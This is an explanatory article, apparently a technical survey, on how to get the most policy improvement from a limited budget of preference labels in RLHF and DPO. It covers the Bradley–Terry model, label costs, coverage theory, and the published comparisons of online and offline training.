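# Getting the most policy improvement from a fixed number of preference labels

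## What a preference label is and what a label budget counts

Preference training improves a language model using comparisons. The model writes two responses to the same prompt, a judge picks the better one, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to give responses like the chosen one more often. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which comes late in a chatbot's training, after the model has learned to predict text and to imitate example answers. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* attributes much of RLHF's success to the fact that it is far easier for both people and AI models to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

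A preference label is one recorded judgement of this kind. Reliable judgements cost money, so a developer can buy only a limited number and has to decide which comparisons to have labelled and how to train on them.

The policy is the language model being trained, treated as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. The reference policy is the same model before preference training. A gold label comes from the source whose judgement the training is meant to satisfy, which may be a person or an LLM judge (a language model prompted to compare responses). The label budget is the number of gold labels a developer may buy, or the amount they may spend on them. Synthetic labels come from a cheaper substitute for the gold source and do not count against the budget.

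### One label, from prompt to update

The policy receives the prompt "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue" and generates two responses separately. It builds each response by drawing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time according to its probabilities. The first response explains scattered sunlight with bouncing balls. The second is correct but relies on the word "wavelength". An annotator reads both and picks the first. The resulting record contains the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one.

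A preference label records which response an annotator preferred, but the chosen response isn't necessarily good. Lambert points out that both responses may be right, or both wrong, and that a model can still learn from the comparison. Annotators often answer on a finer scale, from "slightly better" to "much better", but developers commonly train only on which response was preferred.

To learn from such choices, a training method needs an account of how they arise. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response y to a prompt x a hidden score r(x, y), and makes the chance of a choice depend only on the gap between two scores:

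P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. The higher-scoring response has about a 73% chance when the gap is 1, and about 88% when it is 2. So at a gap of 1, more than a quarter of the labels favour the lower-scoring response, even if every annotator is paying attention. A single label carries at most one bit of information, and usually much less.

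Real annotators seem to be about this noisy. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, had two members of their team judge the same 50 comparisons on each of two tasks. The pair agreed on 80% of the helpfulness comparisons but only 60% of the summary comparisons. Two independent annotators who followed the Bradley–Terry formula would agree about 61% of the time at a score gap of 1 and about 80% at a gap of 2. Fifty comparisons is a small sample, and annotators can also disagree because they want different things, which the formula doesn't account for because it assumes that everybody shares one score.

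### From labels to a better policy

If a developer knew the scores, the aim would be a policy π whose responses score highly on average. In practice the aim includes a restraint:

J(π) = average of r(x, y) over responses from π − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the reference policy. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over the trained policy's own responses. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the trained policy shifts towards responses that the reference policy rarely gives. The number β sets how strongly training penalises this divergence. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: a fitted score is accurate only near the responses used to fit it, and a policy trained without the penalty can collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

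This objective has an exact solution:

π⋆(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The best policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by exp(score/β), and Z(x) rescales the results so that they add up to one. The exponential makes the policy very sensitive to β. If one response scores a point higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's increases by a factor of 2.7 at β = 1, and by a factor of about 22,000 at β = 0.1, the value Banerjee and colleagues used.

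Nobody can apply the formula directly, because the true scores are unknown and Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. There are two main ways around this problem.

The classical route has two stages. A developer first fits a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. Fitting means adjusting the network to maximize the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives the recorded choices. For one label, the loss is −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where y⁺ is the chosen response and y⁻ the rejected one. In the second stage, the policy generates new responses, called rollouts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less so. This stage needs no further labels, and *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs* (Sun, 2023) accordingly describes the reward model as a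 proxy for expensive human feedback.

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, does without the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues took the exact solution and solved it for the score:

r(x, y) = β · log(π⋆(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β · log Z(x)

The awkward term Z(x) depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. What remains contains nothing but probabilities that the two policies can compute. Write h(y) for log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)), the amount by which training has raised a response's log-probability. The DPO loss for one label is then

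loss = −log σ(β · h(y⁺) − β · h(y⁻))

In the blue sky example, the policy and the reference policy are the same before training, so both values of h are zero and the formula gives the annotator's choice a 50% chance. A training step raises the probability of the bouncing balls response and lowers that of the wavelengths response. The size of the step depends on a weight, σ(β · h(y⁻) − β · h(y⁺)), which starts at one half and shrinks as the policy learns to rank the pair correctly. Suppose that after some steps the chosen response has become twice as probable and the rejected one half as probable. At β = 0.1, the formula then gives the annotator's choice a 53% chance and the weight has fallen only to 0.47, so this label still has most of its initial influence on the step size. Pairs that the policy ranks wrongly get the largest weights. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without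 the weighting could make the model degenerate.

Under DPO, a label acts directly on the two responses it compares and affects others only because the same network produces them all. Under the classical route, the label helps train a scoring function that the developer can apply to any number of new responses.

### Offline, batched and online collection

Because the policy changes during training, it matters where the responses in a comparison come from. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish between online and offline learners. An online learner gathers data through its own interactions and uses earlier results to decide what to try next. An offline learner has only a fixed dataset, which may have poor coverage, meaning that it poorly represents what a better policy would do.

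Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a study from Google DeepMind, carry the distinction over to preference labels:

- In offline RLHF, the reference policy writes all the responses. The developer collects every label, fits a reward model once and then trains the policy.
- In periodic RLHF, which amounts to collection in large batches, the developer stops at intervals to train a new reward model and a new policy on all the labels so far. The new policy writes the next batch of responses. The interval in this study was 400 groups of 64 prompts, or 25,600 labels.
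- In online RLHF, both models receive a small update after every 64 labels, and the updated policy writes the next responses at once.

On-policy data are responses from the current policy or a very recent version of it. In reinforcement learning the term strictly means the latest version, but Lambert notes that people who collect preference data use it more loosely, for responses from the current family of models. Public datasets usually aren't on-policy even in this looser sense. For example, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA dataset whose responses came from 17 models.

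Training can also combine offline labels with on-policy rollouts. This happens whenever a developer fits a reward model to a stored dataset and then runs reinforcement learning, since the policy keeps generating new responses for the reward model to score. Sun regards RLHF as an online problem by nature, but one that developers handle with a fixed set of judgements because cost usually makes it infeasible to keep people available to judge every response. Where labels are the scarce resource, "online" and "offline" refer to the labels.

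### The budget as an optimisation problem

Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, state a version of the budget problem exactly. The reference policy writes a pool of responses to each prompt, and any two responses in a pool form a possible comparison; a pool of 20 contains 190 of them. A design D gives each possible comparison a probability. The developer draws n comparisons from D, pays for their labels and trains a policy π̂ₙ(D) by DPO. The problem is to

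choose D so as to maximise the expected value of J(π̂ₙ(D))

where J is the objective above with the true scores in it, and the expectation covers both the random draw of comparisons and the noise in the labels.

Their version trains only with DPO and draws every response from the reference policy before labelling starts, though a developer could choose differently on both. The general problem is to choose a rule for collecting n gold labels and a rule for training on them so that the final policy has the highest expected J. The collection rule may depend on the labels already in hand. *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) treats the sequential form as a "dueling bandit" problem. In each round a prompt arrives, the algorithm proposes two responses, and it learns only which one won. The paper measures label use by the running total of these comparisons.

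J can't be observed because it depends on the hidden scores, so experiments report a win rate instead. Asghari and colleagues had the trained policy and the untrained baseline each answer 1,000 new prompts, then averaged the probability that the judge would prefer the trained policy's answer. The judge was a simulated annotator, a reward model trained by Google on human feedback and used in place of people throughout. Simulated annotators are common in this research because comparing several methods at 200,000 human labels each would be prohibitively expensive.

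Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that making a reward model as accurate as possible is a different goal from improving the policy as much as possible. Accuracy is the share of pairs that a reward model ranks in the same order as the true scores, so it doesn't depend on how far apart the model's scores are. If two reward models rank response A above response B, one by a margin of 0.01 and the other by a margin of 1, they are equally accurate on this pair. But in the exact solution at β = 0.1, the smaller margin multiplies A's probability relative to B's by about 1.1, and the larger one by about 22,000.

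Razin and colleagues showed that the speed of learning depends on the variance of the reward model's scores across responses that the policy is likely to give. Their lower bound on training time scales as the variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of a thousand raises the bound tenfold. They also constructed a case in which a perfectly accurate reward model improves the policy arbitrarily more slowly than one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. That case relies on a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each response, and it proves only that accuracy is not enough. But in their experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on a learned reward model could work better than training on the true reward when the learned model's scores were more spread out.

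Where a reward model makes errors also matters. A label that corrects the ranking of two responses the policy would never give improves the reward model's measured accuracy without changing the policy.

### What a label costs

A model generates a response in a few hundred steps of computation, on hardware that serves many requests at once, but an annotator has to read a pair of responses to judge it. Figures from Wang and colleagues imply that the average comparison in HelpSteer3-Preference is about 6,000 characters long, perhaps a thousand words, including the conversation so far and both responses. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), a study of individual annotators, timed 21 people on 100 items from each of two datasets and found that one choice took 56 to 57 seconds of active work. Explaining their reasoning afterwards took the same people about five times as long as choosing.

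Labelling response pairs costs more than generating them, even when an LLM is the judge. Banerjee and colleagues generated more than 100,000 short conversations, each ending in a pair of responses, for $15.56 at commercial token prices. Labelling 105,882 of the pairs with an LLM judge then cost $1,052.67, partly because they asked the judge about each pair 32 times and took the majority answer, and partly because the judge was a larger model than the generator and wrote about 390 tokens per verdict. Even a single verdict cost about twice as much as generating the pair.

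Lambert puts the price of a human label at about $1 or more as of 2026, sometimes above $10 per prompt, and the price of AI feedback at less than a cent. Banerjee and colleagues estimate $1.30 to $1.55 for a human label and one to two cents for a synthetic one. They calculated the human figure by dividing the $60,000 or more that an earlier project had paid its crowdworkers by the number of samples. That figure calls for some caution because it reflects 2022 wages for red-teaming, in which people try to provoke a model into harmful answers, and includes only the annotators' pay.

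The price of a label depends heavily on how much there is to read and who can judge it. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), human labels for hate speech in TikTok comments cost 8.3 cents each, while labels from the language model GPT-5.2 cost a tenth of a cent. Some of the legal experts in *JudgmentBench* (2026) took part unpaid through their law firms, but those recruited by a data company typically earned $100 to $150 an hour. At that rate, a one-minute judgement costs about $2 and a ten-minute one about $20. On hard tasks, a few expert labels may be worth more than many cheap ones.

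LLM judges are not always cheap either. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) estimated that GPT-5.2 Pro cost about $0.36 per example, assuming 10,000 tokens each, and that a self-hosted model cost a quarter of a cent. Three crowdworkers together cost £0.41 per example in the same study. These were sentiment labels, but the same arithmetic applies to preference labels, so a developer who trusts only the strongest available judge and lets it reason at length may pay close to what human labels cost.

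### What to count

A budget in labels is the simplest to compare across experiments, and the only sensible one when the annotator is simulated and free. But it can hide how many judgements go into each label. Wang and colleagues required three to five independent annotators for each of the 40,476 samples in HelpSteer3-Preference, so the dataset took at least 121,000 human judgements, each with a short written justification. Banerjee and colleagues used 32 judge calls for each synthetic label. Counting judgements or calls reveals a choice that a count of finished labels hides, between asking several times about one pair and asking once about several pairs.

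A budget measured in money can be used to compare label sources of different quality, but the comparison changes as prices do. Lambert describes a data vendor contract of about $500,000 as small. At $1 to $10 a comparison, that buys 50,000 to 500,000 labels. Annotator hours are the better unit when qualified annotators are scarce. At 57 seconds each, 20,000 labels take about 317 hours of uninterrupted work.

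All these measures leave out other expenses that a developer can take on to need fewer labels. Rollouts are the cheapest of these. Singhal and colleagues sample 20 responses to each prompt and send at most one pair to the gold source. The online method of Asghari and colleagues samples 16 responses to a prompt, requests a label comparing two of them, and then samples 16 responses to another prompt without requesting a label, for a total of 32 rollouts per label. At Banerjee and colleagues' generation prices, which are for a small model, 32 responses cost about a quarter of a cent.

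Training compute can be a larger expense. Asghari and colleagues observe that periodic collection works better with more frequent retraining, but each retraining starts from scratch, so the computation soon becomes onerous. Studies that match budgets in dollars often leave this expense out. For example, the experiments by Banerjee and colleagues used about 9,650 GPU-hours in total, none of which is counted in their annotation budgets.

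Human labels also take time to arrive. They usually come in batches because, as Han and colleagues note, annotators are easier to coordinate when the comparisons are selected in advance. In the contract that Lambert describes, the vendor delivers weekly for six weeks, the early batches are used largely for calibration, and work in popular fields such as mathematics or coding must be booked weeks ahead. Six deliveries allow at most six rounds in which a newer policy generates the responses. Collecting 20,000 labels online at 64 a round takes 313 rounds. An LLM judge can label each round within minutes, but a vendor that took a day per round would need more than ten months.

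## Deciding between stored and fresh responses: the coverage argument

Collecting labels in several rounds, with a newer policy generating each round's responses, takes longer than collecting them all offline, but the later labels may compare better responses. A simple count shows how much this can matter.

### One round of labels or two

Suppose the best answers to questions like the blue sky one use an everyday analogy, such as the bouncing balls, and 1% of the reference policy's responses do this. If a developer labels 1,000 pairs of its responses, about 20 pairs will contain an analogy. The other 980 or so will contain only weaker answers.

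If the budget is split into two rounds of 500 pairs, the first round has about 10 pairs with an analogy. If training on that round raises the share of responses with analogies from 1% to 20%, about 180 pairs (36%) in the second round contain at least one. Both responses use an analogy in about 20 of those, so the other 160 compare the best kind of answer with another kind. In the exact solution at β = 0.1, responses with analogies need an estimated score only 0.32 points above the rest to produce this jump.

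But ten noisy labels may be misleading. If analogies score one point higher, each wins its comparison 73% of the time, but they still have about a 10% chance of winning five or fewer out of ten. The developer would then have no reason to make them more common, so the first round has to be large enough to give a reliable signal.

The plan fails when the best response is very rare. If the reference policy uses an analogy 0.01% of the time, a first round of 500 pairs has a 90% chance of containing none. Training then has no direct evidence about analogies, and the second round is about as likely to miss them. Yet if analogies score one point higher than everything else, the exact solution at β = 0.1 uses them 69% of the time.

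Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, proved that DPO can fail even when every pair comes from the current policy. In their example, there are only two possible responses, and the reference policy almost never gives the better one. With constant probability, every policy that online DPO produces stays at least 1/8 below the best achievable J until it has used more than ½ · exp(1/(8β)) labels. That is about six labels at β = 0.05 but about 134,000 at β = 0.01. Their remedy is to add an exploration bonus to the training objective, which encourages unfamiliar responses.

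### Measuring coverage

Coverage describes how well the sampled responses represent those that a better policy would give. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, use a standard definition based on a ratio of probabilities. The reference policy has global coverage with coefficient C if, for every policy π, every prompt x and every response y,

π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ≤ C

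A larger coefficient means worse coverage. If a policy always gives the best response, its coefficient is 100 when the reference policy gives that response 1% of the time, and 10,000 when the reference policy gives it 0.01% of the time. For real text the coefficient is usually extremely large, because any particular long response is very improbable. A response of 50 tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of about one in 10¹⁵.

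Labels on one response can still teach a model about others that resemble it, and a more useful definition takes this into account. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, describe each response by a list of d numbers, its features φ(x, y), and study policies of the form

π_θ(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(θ · φ(x, y))

Learning the policy then means learning the weights θ. A comparison gives information about θ only where the features of the two responses differ. If almost no sampled responses contain an analogy, even a large number of labels will give little information about the weight on analogies.

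Their coefficient therefore compares how much the features vary under a policy π and under the target policy π⋆. The matrix V(π) is the covariance of the features across π's responses to a prompt, averaged over prompts. The coefficient of π with respect to π⋆ is the smallest C for which V(π⋆) ≤ C · V(π) in every direction of feature space.

With a single yes-or-no feature, the coverage coefficient is the target policy's variance divided by the reference policy's. Suppose the target policy uses an analogy in half its responses, so its variance is 0.25. If the reference policy uses an analogy in 1% of its responses, its variance is 0.0099 and the coefficient is about 25. Once training has raised that share to 20%, the variance is 0.16 and the coefficient is about 1.6. If the share were only 0.01%, the coefficient would be about 2,500.

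### How coverage improves from round to round

Kim and colleagues first proved a limit on learning from reference responses. Let R be the largest distance that θ may have to move from the reference policy to the target, and let C be the worst coefficient among all policies within distance R of the target. With n labelled pairs sampled from the reference policy, the worst-case error in θ is at least of order √(C/n), so reducing the error to ε takes at least on the order of C/ε² labels. The limit applies to every way of learning from those labels, so adding a reward model doesn't avoid it. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, found the same C/ε² dependence in an offline method that learns multi-step tasks from pairwise preferences, though they define C and ε differently.

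On-policy DPO escapes the limit because its coefficient changes during training. Let r be the distance between the current θ and the target, and C(r) the worst coefficient at that distance. Kim and colleagues showed that after a round of n labels on the current policy's responses, the new distance satisfies

r_new² ≤ A · C(r) / n

where A collects the constants. A smaller distance means a smaller coefficient, which makes the next n labels more informative and reduces the distance further. They call this the coverage improvement principle.

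This example assumes that C(r) equals its upper bound, exp(2r), and that the inequality holds with equality. At a starting distance of 3, the coefficient is about 400. With 200 × A labels per round, the distance falls to 1.4 after the first round, 0.29 after the second and 0.095 after the third, for a total of 600 × A labels. Using all 600 × A labels on reference responses would leave the distance at 0.82, and reducing it to 0.1 that way would take about 40,000 × A labels.

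In general, each round needs a number of labels proportional to C and shrinks the distance by a constant factor, so the number of rounds grows only with ln(1/ε). The total is therefore about C · ln(1/ε) labels on-policy, compared with C/ε² offline. At ε = 0.1, that is 2.3C compared with 100C, or about 43 times fewer labels. Here ε is a distance between weights, which doesn't translate directly into win rate.

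The short form leaves out a term. In full, on-policy DPO needs R²/ε² or C · ln(R/ε) labels, whichever is larger. With C = 400 and R = 3, this gives about 1,360 labels at ε = 0.1, 29 times fewer than the 40,000 needed offline. At ε = 0.01, the R²/ε² term is larger, and on-policy DPO needs 90,000 labels against 4 million offline. Kim and colleagues call the difference an exponential separation in overhead, but at high precision both methods need labels in proportion to 1/ε², and fresh responses remove the factor of C.

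These figures also omit large constants. The required batch size contains the factor 52 · exp(4βR) · d^(2/p) / λ, multiplied by a logarithm. Here p, between 1 and 2, sets how distance is measured, and λ is the smallest variance of the target policy's features in any direction, which is at most about 1/d. If β is about 1/R, as the short form requires, 52 · exp(4βR) is about 2,800. With ten features and ordinary distance (p = 2), the rest of the factor is at least about 100. At ε = 0.1, the number of labels that provably suffices on-policy is then larger than the number that is provably necessary offline. The theorem shows how the two requirements grow, but a developer with 5,000 labels can't use it to predict which plan will do better.

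### What the proof needs

The fast convergence result holds under several conditions:

- Labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the annotator's preferences are exactly the ones the policy should satisfy. If the annotator has a bias, the policy converges to that bias.
- The target is a linear softmax policy, meaning that it has the form π_θ above with fixed features. In a real language model, training also changes the features.
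- The target policy's responses vary in every direction of feature space, so that λ is above zero.
- Every batch exceeds a minimum size proportional to C. In the 0.01% example, 500 pairs were too few.
- The coefficient grows with distance from the target in a regular way, a mild condition that exp(2r) satisfies.

In the analysis, each update also uses only the newest batch of labels. A developer would normally keep the older ones, so the proof is pessimistic in this respect.

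Rounds can differ in size. Kim and colleagues showed that if the coefficient rises steeply enough with distance, using a large first batch, progressively smaller middle batches and a large last batch reduces the total number of labels to roughly the number in the first and last batches. The first batch has to overcome poor coverage, and the last provides precision.

Two rounds of labelling may capture most of the benefit. In *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) analysed a plan that labels reference responses, trains an intermediate policy, labels that policy's responses and then fits the final reward model to both sets. Apart from constants and logarithms, the first round needs D²/β² labels and the second needs 1/(βε), where D² is their coverage coefficient and ε is the shortfall in J. Poor coverage therefore adds labels only to the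 first round, and that number doesn't grow as ε shrinks. The omitted constants include a factor exponential in the range of the scores, which they describe as common in this literature. The plan suits human annotators because nobody has to label while the model is being updated.

Kim and colleagues also proposed a two-round design that removes the dependence on C. In each round, half the pairs come from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution that the developer calculates before training. The calculation uses G-optimal design, a method from classical statistics for choosing measurements to minimize the largest uncertainty in any prediction. For each prompt, the developer finds the mix of responses that best determines the scores of all the others, and then finds the mix of prompts that does the same across the whole set. With this design, on the order of dR²/ε² labels per round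 are enough, again ignoring logarithmic factors, even if the reference policy almost never gives the best response.

The design is hard to use because its calculation has to consider every possible response to every prompt. A developer could run the calculation on a finite pool of candidate responses, but it would then cover only the responses in that pool. Kim and colleagues didn't test the design on a language model.

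### On-policy DPO in practice

They did test on-policy DPO itself, with simulated annotators. In the first experiment, a 1.4-billion-parameter model summarised Reddit posts and a larger reward model labelled the summaries. In each of five rounds, the current policy wrote two new summaries of every post. The comparison policy trained for five passes on the first round's labels. Averaged over five runs, on-policy DPO improved strongly, while the comparison policy levelled off early and even got worse after its first pass.

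The second experiment measured Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on a standard set of instructions. Before this training, the model scored 32.0%. On-policy DPO raised the score to 39.8% after one round, 43.2% after two and 45.4% after three. Training for three passes over a fixed set of labels raised it to 41.3%.

These results fit the theory but don't measure label efficiency. On-policy DPO received new labels in every round, so it ended up using about five times as many as the offline policy in the first experiment and three times as many in the second. After one round on the chat task, before it had any extra labels, it was 1.5 points behind the offline policy that had made three passes. A fair test would give the offline policy the same number of labels by labeling additional reference responses.

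The chat experiments also showed a problem with training over several rounds. A method called REBEL penalises divergence from the previous round's policy instead of from the reference policy. Each round then multiplies the probabilities by exp(score/β) again, so K rounds have the same effect as dividing β by K, and the policy drifts towards giving only its highest-scoring response. REBEL's win rate peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth, while a corrected version kept improving and reached 44.1%.

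### When stored responses are worth keeping

The offline limit above applies to responses from the reference policy. If a stored dataset came from other models, the coverage of those models matters instead, and it may be better. Varied responses from several strong models can include good answers that the current policy would almost never produce. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) reports that on-policy data were three times as effective as stored data for Llama-3 but only 0.4 times as effective for Zephyr, another open chat model. The paper attributes this difference to alignment having an early stage in which a model needs diverse responses and a later one in which it needs high-quality ones. The early need for diversity fits the coverage argument, since a policy that rarely gives good answers can't supply useful comparisons by itself.

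A developer can also combine stored and fresh responses. In *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2024) start from an existing labelled dataset and add new labels during training. In each round, the current policy contributes to a new pair, an annotator labels it, and DPO trains the policy on all the new pairs and a random sample of the stored ones. The method also includes an exploration bonus.

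The benefit of combining stored and new labels depends on what the stored labels leave unknown. With d features, any method that uses only stored labels or only new ones has a worst-case shortfall of at least order √(d²/n) after n labels. Bose and colleagues bound the shortfall of the combined method by order √(d · d_h / T), where T is the number of new labels and d_h is the number of feature directions that the stored data cover poorly. If the stored data cover 25 of 100 directions poorly, the combined method needs a quarter as many new labels as a method that uses only new ones, ignoring constants. The stored responses don't have to be good. A comparison of two mediocre answers can show how much accuracy matters relative to length, so the new labels can go to the remaining questions.

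The evidence so far is a small simulation by Bose and colleagues with 500 possible responses, each described by 100 numbers. The combined method received 500 stored pairs from the reference policy, which counted towards its label total. It came closer to the best policy than purely online or purely offline methods with the same number of labels. New labels were added five at a time, in far more frequent batches than a human labelling vendor could deliver.

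### New responses without new labels

A developer who can't buy more labels can still generate new responses, and Song and colleagues showed why these help. The KL penalty is an average over responses from the trained policy, but DPO doesn't sample from that policy. It controls only the probabilities of labelled responses, so unlabelled responses can become more likely.

The proof uses three possible responses, and the reference policy gives only the first two. Suppose DPO learns the scores of those two almost perfectly, with each 0.01 too low. At β = 0.1, the formula then makes both about 10% less probable than they should be. Probabilities must sum to 1, so the missing 10% goes to the third response. Because the reference policy never gives that response, the KL divergence is infinite and J is minus infinity.

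Song and colleagues concluded that DPO needs global coverage for any performance guarantee. Reinforcement learning on a fitted reward model needs only partial coverage, because the penalty for diverging from the reference policy is computed on the policy's own rollouts during training. If the reward model's scores stay between −R′ and R′ and the penalty has weight β, the trained policy's divergence from the reference can't exceed 2R′/β, so the probability ratio has to be bounded only for policies within that limit. This condition can still be demanding. With R′ = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 20, which allows policies very different from the reference.

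Song and colleagues' hybrid algorithm, HyPO, keeps the DPO loss on the labelled pairs and adds a KL penalty calculated on fresh, unlabelled rollouts. (Bose and colleagues' method is also called Hybrid Preference Optimization, but it collects new labels.) On the Reddit summaries, judged by GPT-4, HyPO raised the win rate from 42.2% to 46.4% for a 1.4-billion-parameter model and from 44.4% to 50.5% for a 2.8-billion-parameter one. Divergence from the reference policy fell by 40% and 29% respectively. On the chat task, the length-corrected win rate rose from 28.4% to 30.7%. HyPO needed no additional labels, only computation for the rollouts. Song and colleagues acknowledge that its win rate on summaries remained below that of full reinforcement learning with a reward model.

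### Why rollouts help if they add no information

The success of rollouts is puzzling because a reward model's information about preferences comes entirely from the labels, so using it to score a new response adds no new preference data. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) make this point in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* using the data processing inequality, which states that processing data can lose information about its source but can't add any. Fresh gold labels can help because they contain new information, but that explanation doesn't work for rollouts scored by a learned model.

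They also proved that rollouts make no difference in an idealised setting. If the reward model and the policy can represent exactly the same scoring functions, and a developer optimises each perfectly, the two-stage method and DPO give the same policy, regardless of coverage or the number of labels. Song and colleagues reached a different conclusion because they capped the reward model's scores but not the scores implied by a DPO policy.

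In practice, offline and online DPO produce different policies. Swamy and colleagues trained both on the Reddit summaries, with the same labels, starting model and DPO loss. For the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and worst. The online version did clearly better. A round of online DPO even improved a policy already trained with offline DPO on the same human labels, and a second offline pass didn't account for the improvement.

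Several explanations for the online version's advantage didn't fit the results. Weaker regularisation in the offline version couldn't fully explain it, because both versions used the same regulariser. If additional rollouts simply made the policy easier to optimise, adding prompts to nearly triple the number of training pairs should have helped, but it barely did. The advantage also didn't depend on training the reward model on a wider range of responses, since it persisted when all the labelled summaries came from a single policy. Reward models did rank new responses better than DPO policies did, but this left unexplained why they also predicted held-out labels better on familiar kinds of responses.

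Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging a response is a simpler skill than producing one. Judging a route through a maze only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while producing one requires knowing the right turn at every junction. A limited set of labels may therefore be enough to learn the judging rule but too few to learn the policy directly. Reinforcement learning then uses computation to find a policy that does well under the rule, and only has to consider policies that some simple rule would favour.

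DPO has no such shortcut, even though its policy can be read as a reward model that scores a response by summing a term for each token. To choose a token well, the policy has to account for everything that might follow it, so DPO has to use the labels to learn the harder skill from the start.

This account predicts that rollouts will stop helping when judging is as hard as producing. To test this, Swamy and colleagues first limited summaries to two words, which makes them much easier to produce, and the online advantage shrank to about 1 percentage point. They then replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words a summary shares, in order, with one written by a person. Scoring by this measure requires knowing the human summary, and anyone who knows it can copy it. With this measure, the online version gave no improvement, but another offline pass gave a slight one, so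 the policy still had room to improve.

The two-word test does not clearly favour the judging account, because the coverage argument predicts the same result. There are far fewer two-word summaries than long ones, so a fixed set of labels covers them better. The ROUGE-L test separates the two explanations better because the summaries stayed long. Reward models much smaller than the policy also selected summaries about as well as full-sized ones, which supports the judging account because this is what we would expect if the rule is simple. But all of these tests concern summaries by fairly small models, and Swamy and colleagues say only that they found the least evidence against this hypothesis.

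If they are right, rollouts should stop helping once there are enough labels to teach the policy directly. They looked for that point by training on increasing fractions of the summary dataset, but the online version stayed 10 to 12 percentage points ahead throughout, even on the full dataset.

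## Comparing online and offline training at equal label counts

Swamy and colleagues' rollout experiments used the same human labels for online and offline training, but online training also received synthetic labels from a reward model. Many other comparisons are less even. A run that gathers labels during training often ends up with more of them, or with labels from a better judge. Its higher win rate is then weak evidence that a label on fresh responses improves the policy more than a label on old ones.

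### Early results with unequal labels

In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made DPO online by using an LLM as the annotator. At each training step the policy, a small version of Google's PaLM 2, wrote two responses to each of 128 prompts. A large version of PaLM 2 picked the better response in each pair, and DPO updated the policy. The offline policy trained on stored human labels for prompts from the same dataset. On Reddit summaries, human raters preferred the online policy's output in 64% of comparisons and the offline policy's in 8%, with ties in the rest. On helpfulness, the figures were 59% and 20%.

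The online and offline policies differed in both the number and the source of their labels. On the summaries, the offline policy began to overfit its fixed dataset at about step 3,500, and the online policy overtook it after step 4,000. By then the judge had labelled about 512,000 pairs.

The online policy's performance depended heavily on the source of its labels. When the large judge supplied them, the online policy won 82% of automatic comparisons with the offline one. It won 47% with a medium-sized judge and 36% with a judge no bigger than the policy itself. Human raters scored the last pair almost equally, at 3.41 and 3.46 out of 5. Fresh labels from a weak judge therefore did no better than stored labels from people. On the helpfulness task, however, a somewhat larger policy trained on labels from the smallest judge beat its offline counterpart 59% of the time.

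Guo and colleagues also ran online DPO with a reward model in place of the large judge. The resulting policy won fewer than 30% of comparisons against the policy trained on the judge's labels, although both trained on their own fresh responses. This suggests that new gold labels add something that a frozen reward model can't supply, but the judge gave far more gold labels than a developer with a small budget could buy.

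### The same gold labels, with synthetic ones added

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) gave online and offline training the same gold labels in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They took four public preference datasets and trained an 11-billion-parameter model on each as a simulated annotator to relabel every pair. The offline policy trained directly on these pairs. For the online policy, they first fitted a smaller preference model to the same pairs. This model then labelled new pairs that the policy wrote during training, 32 at a time for 4,000 steps, for a total of 128,000 synthetic labels. Both policies used IPO, a relative of DPO that pushes the difference between two log-probability changes towards a fixed target.

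Like the experiments of Swamy and colleagues, the design tests rollouts labelled by a learned model. It does not test the effect of using the same number of new gold labels.

Tang and colleagues measured each policy's win rate and its KL divergence from the reference policy at many points in training, then compared the online and offline policies at equal divergence. As training continues, a policy moves away from the reference policy, and its true win rate first rises and then falls. The fall is called over-optimisation, and it happens because the preference model and the finite dataset both reflect preferences imperfectly, so a policy can be optimised too far against either. If they had compared only the final policies, they could have mistaken a difference in training length for a difference between the methods. At equal divergence, the online policy generally had the higher win rate,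 and its peak was higher on all four datasets. The difference was large for summaries and helpfulness, and smaller for harmlessness and for conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots side by side. Tuning doesn't explain the online policy's advantage, since they tried many settings offline and only one online.

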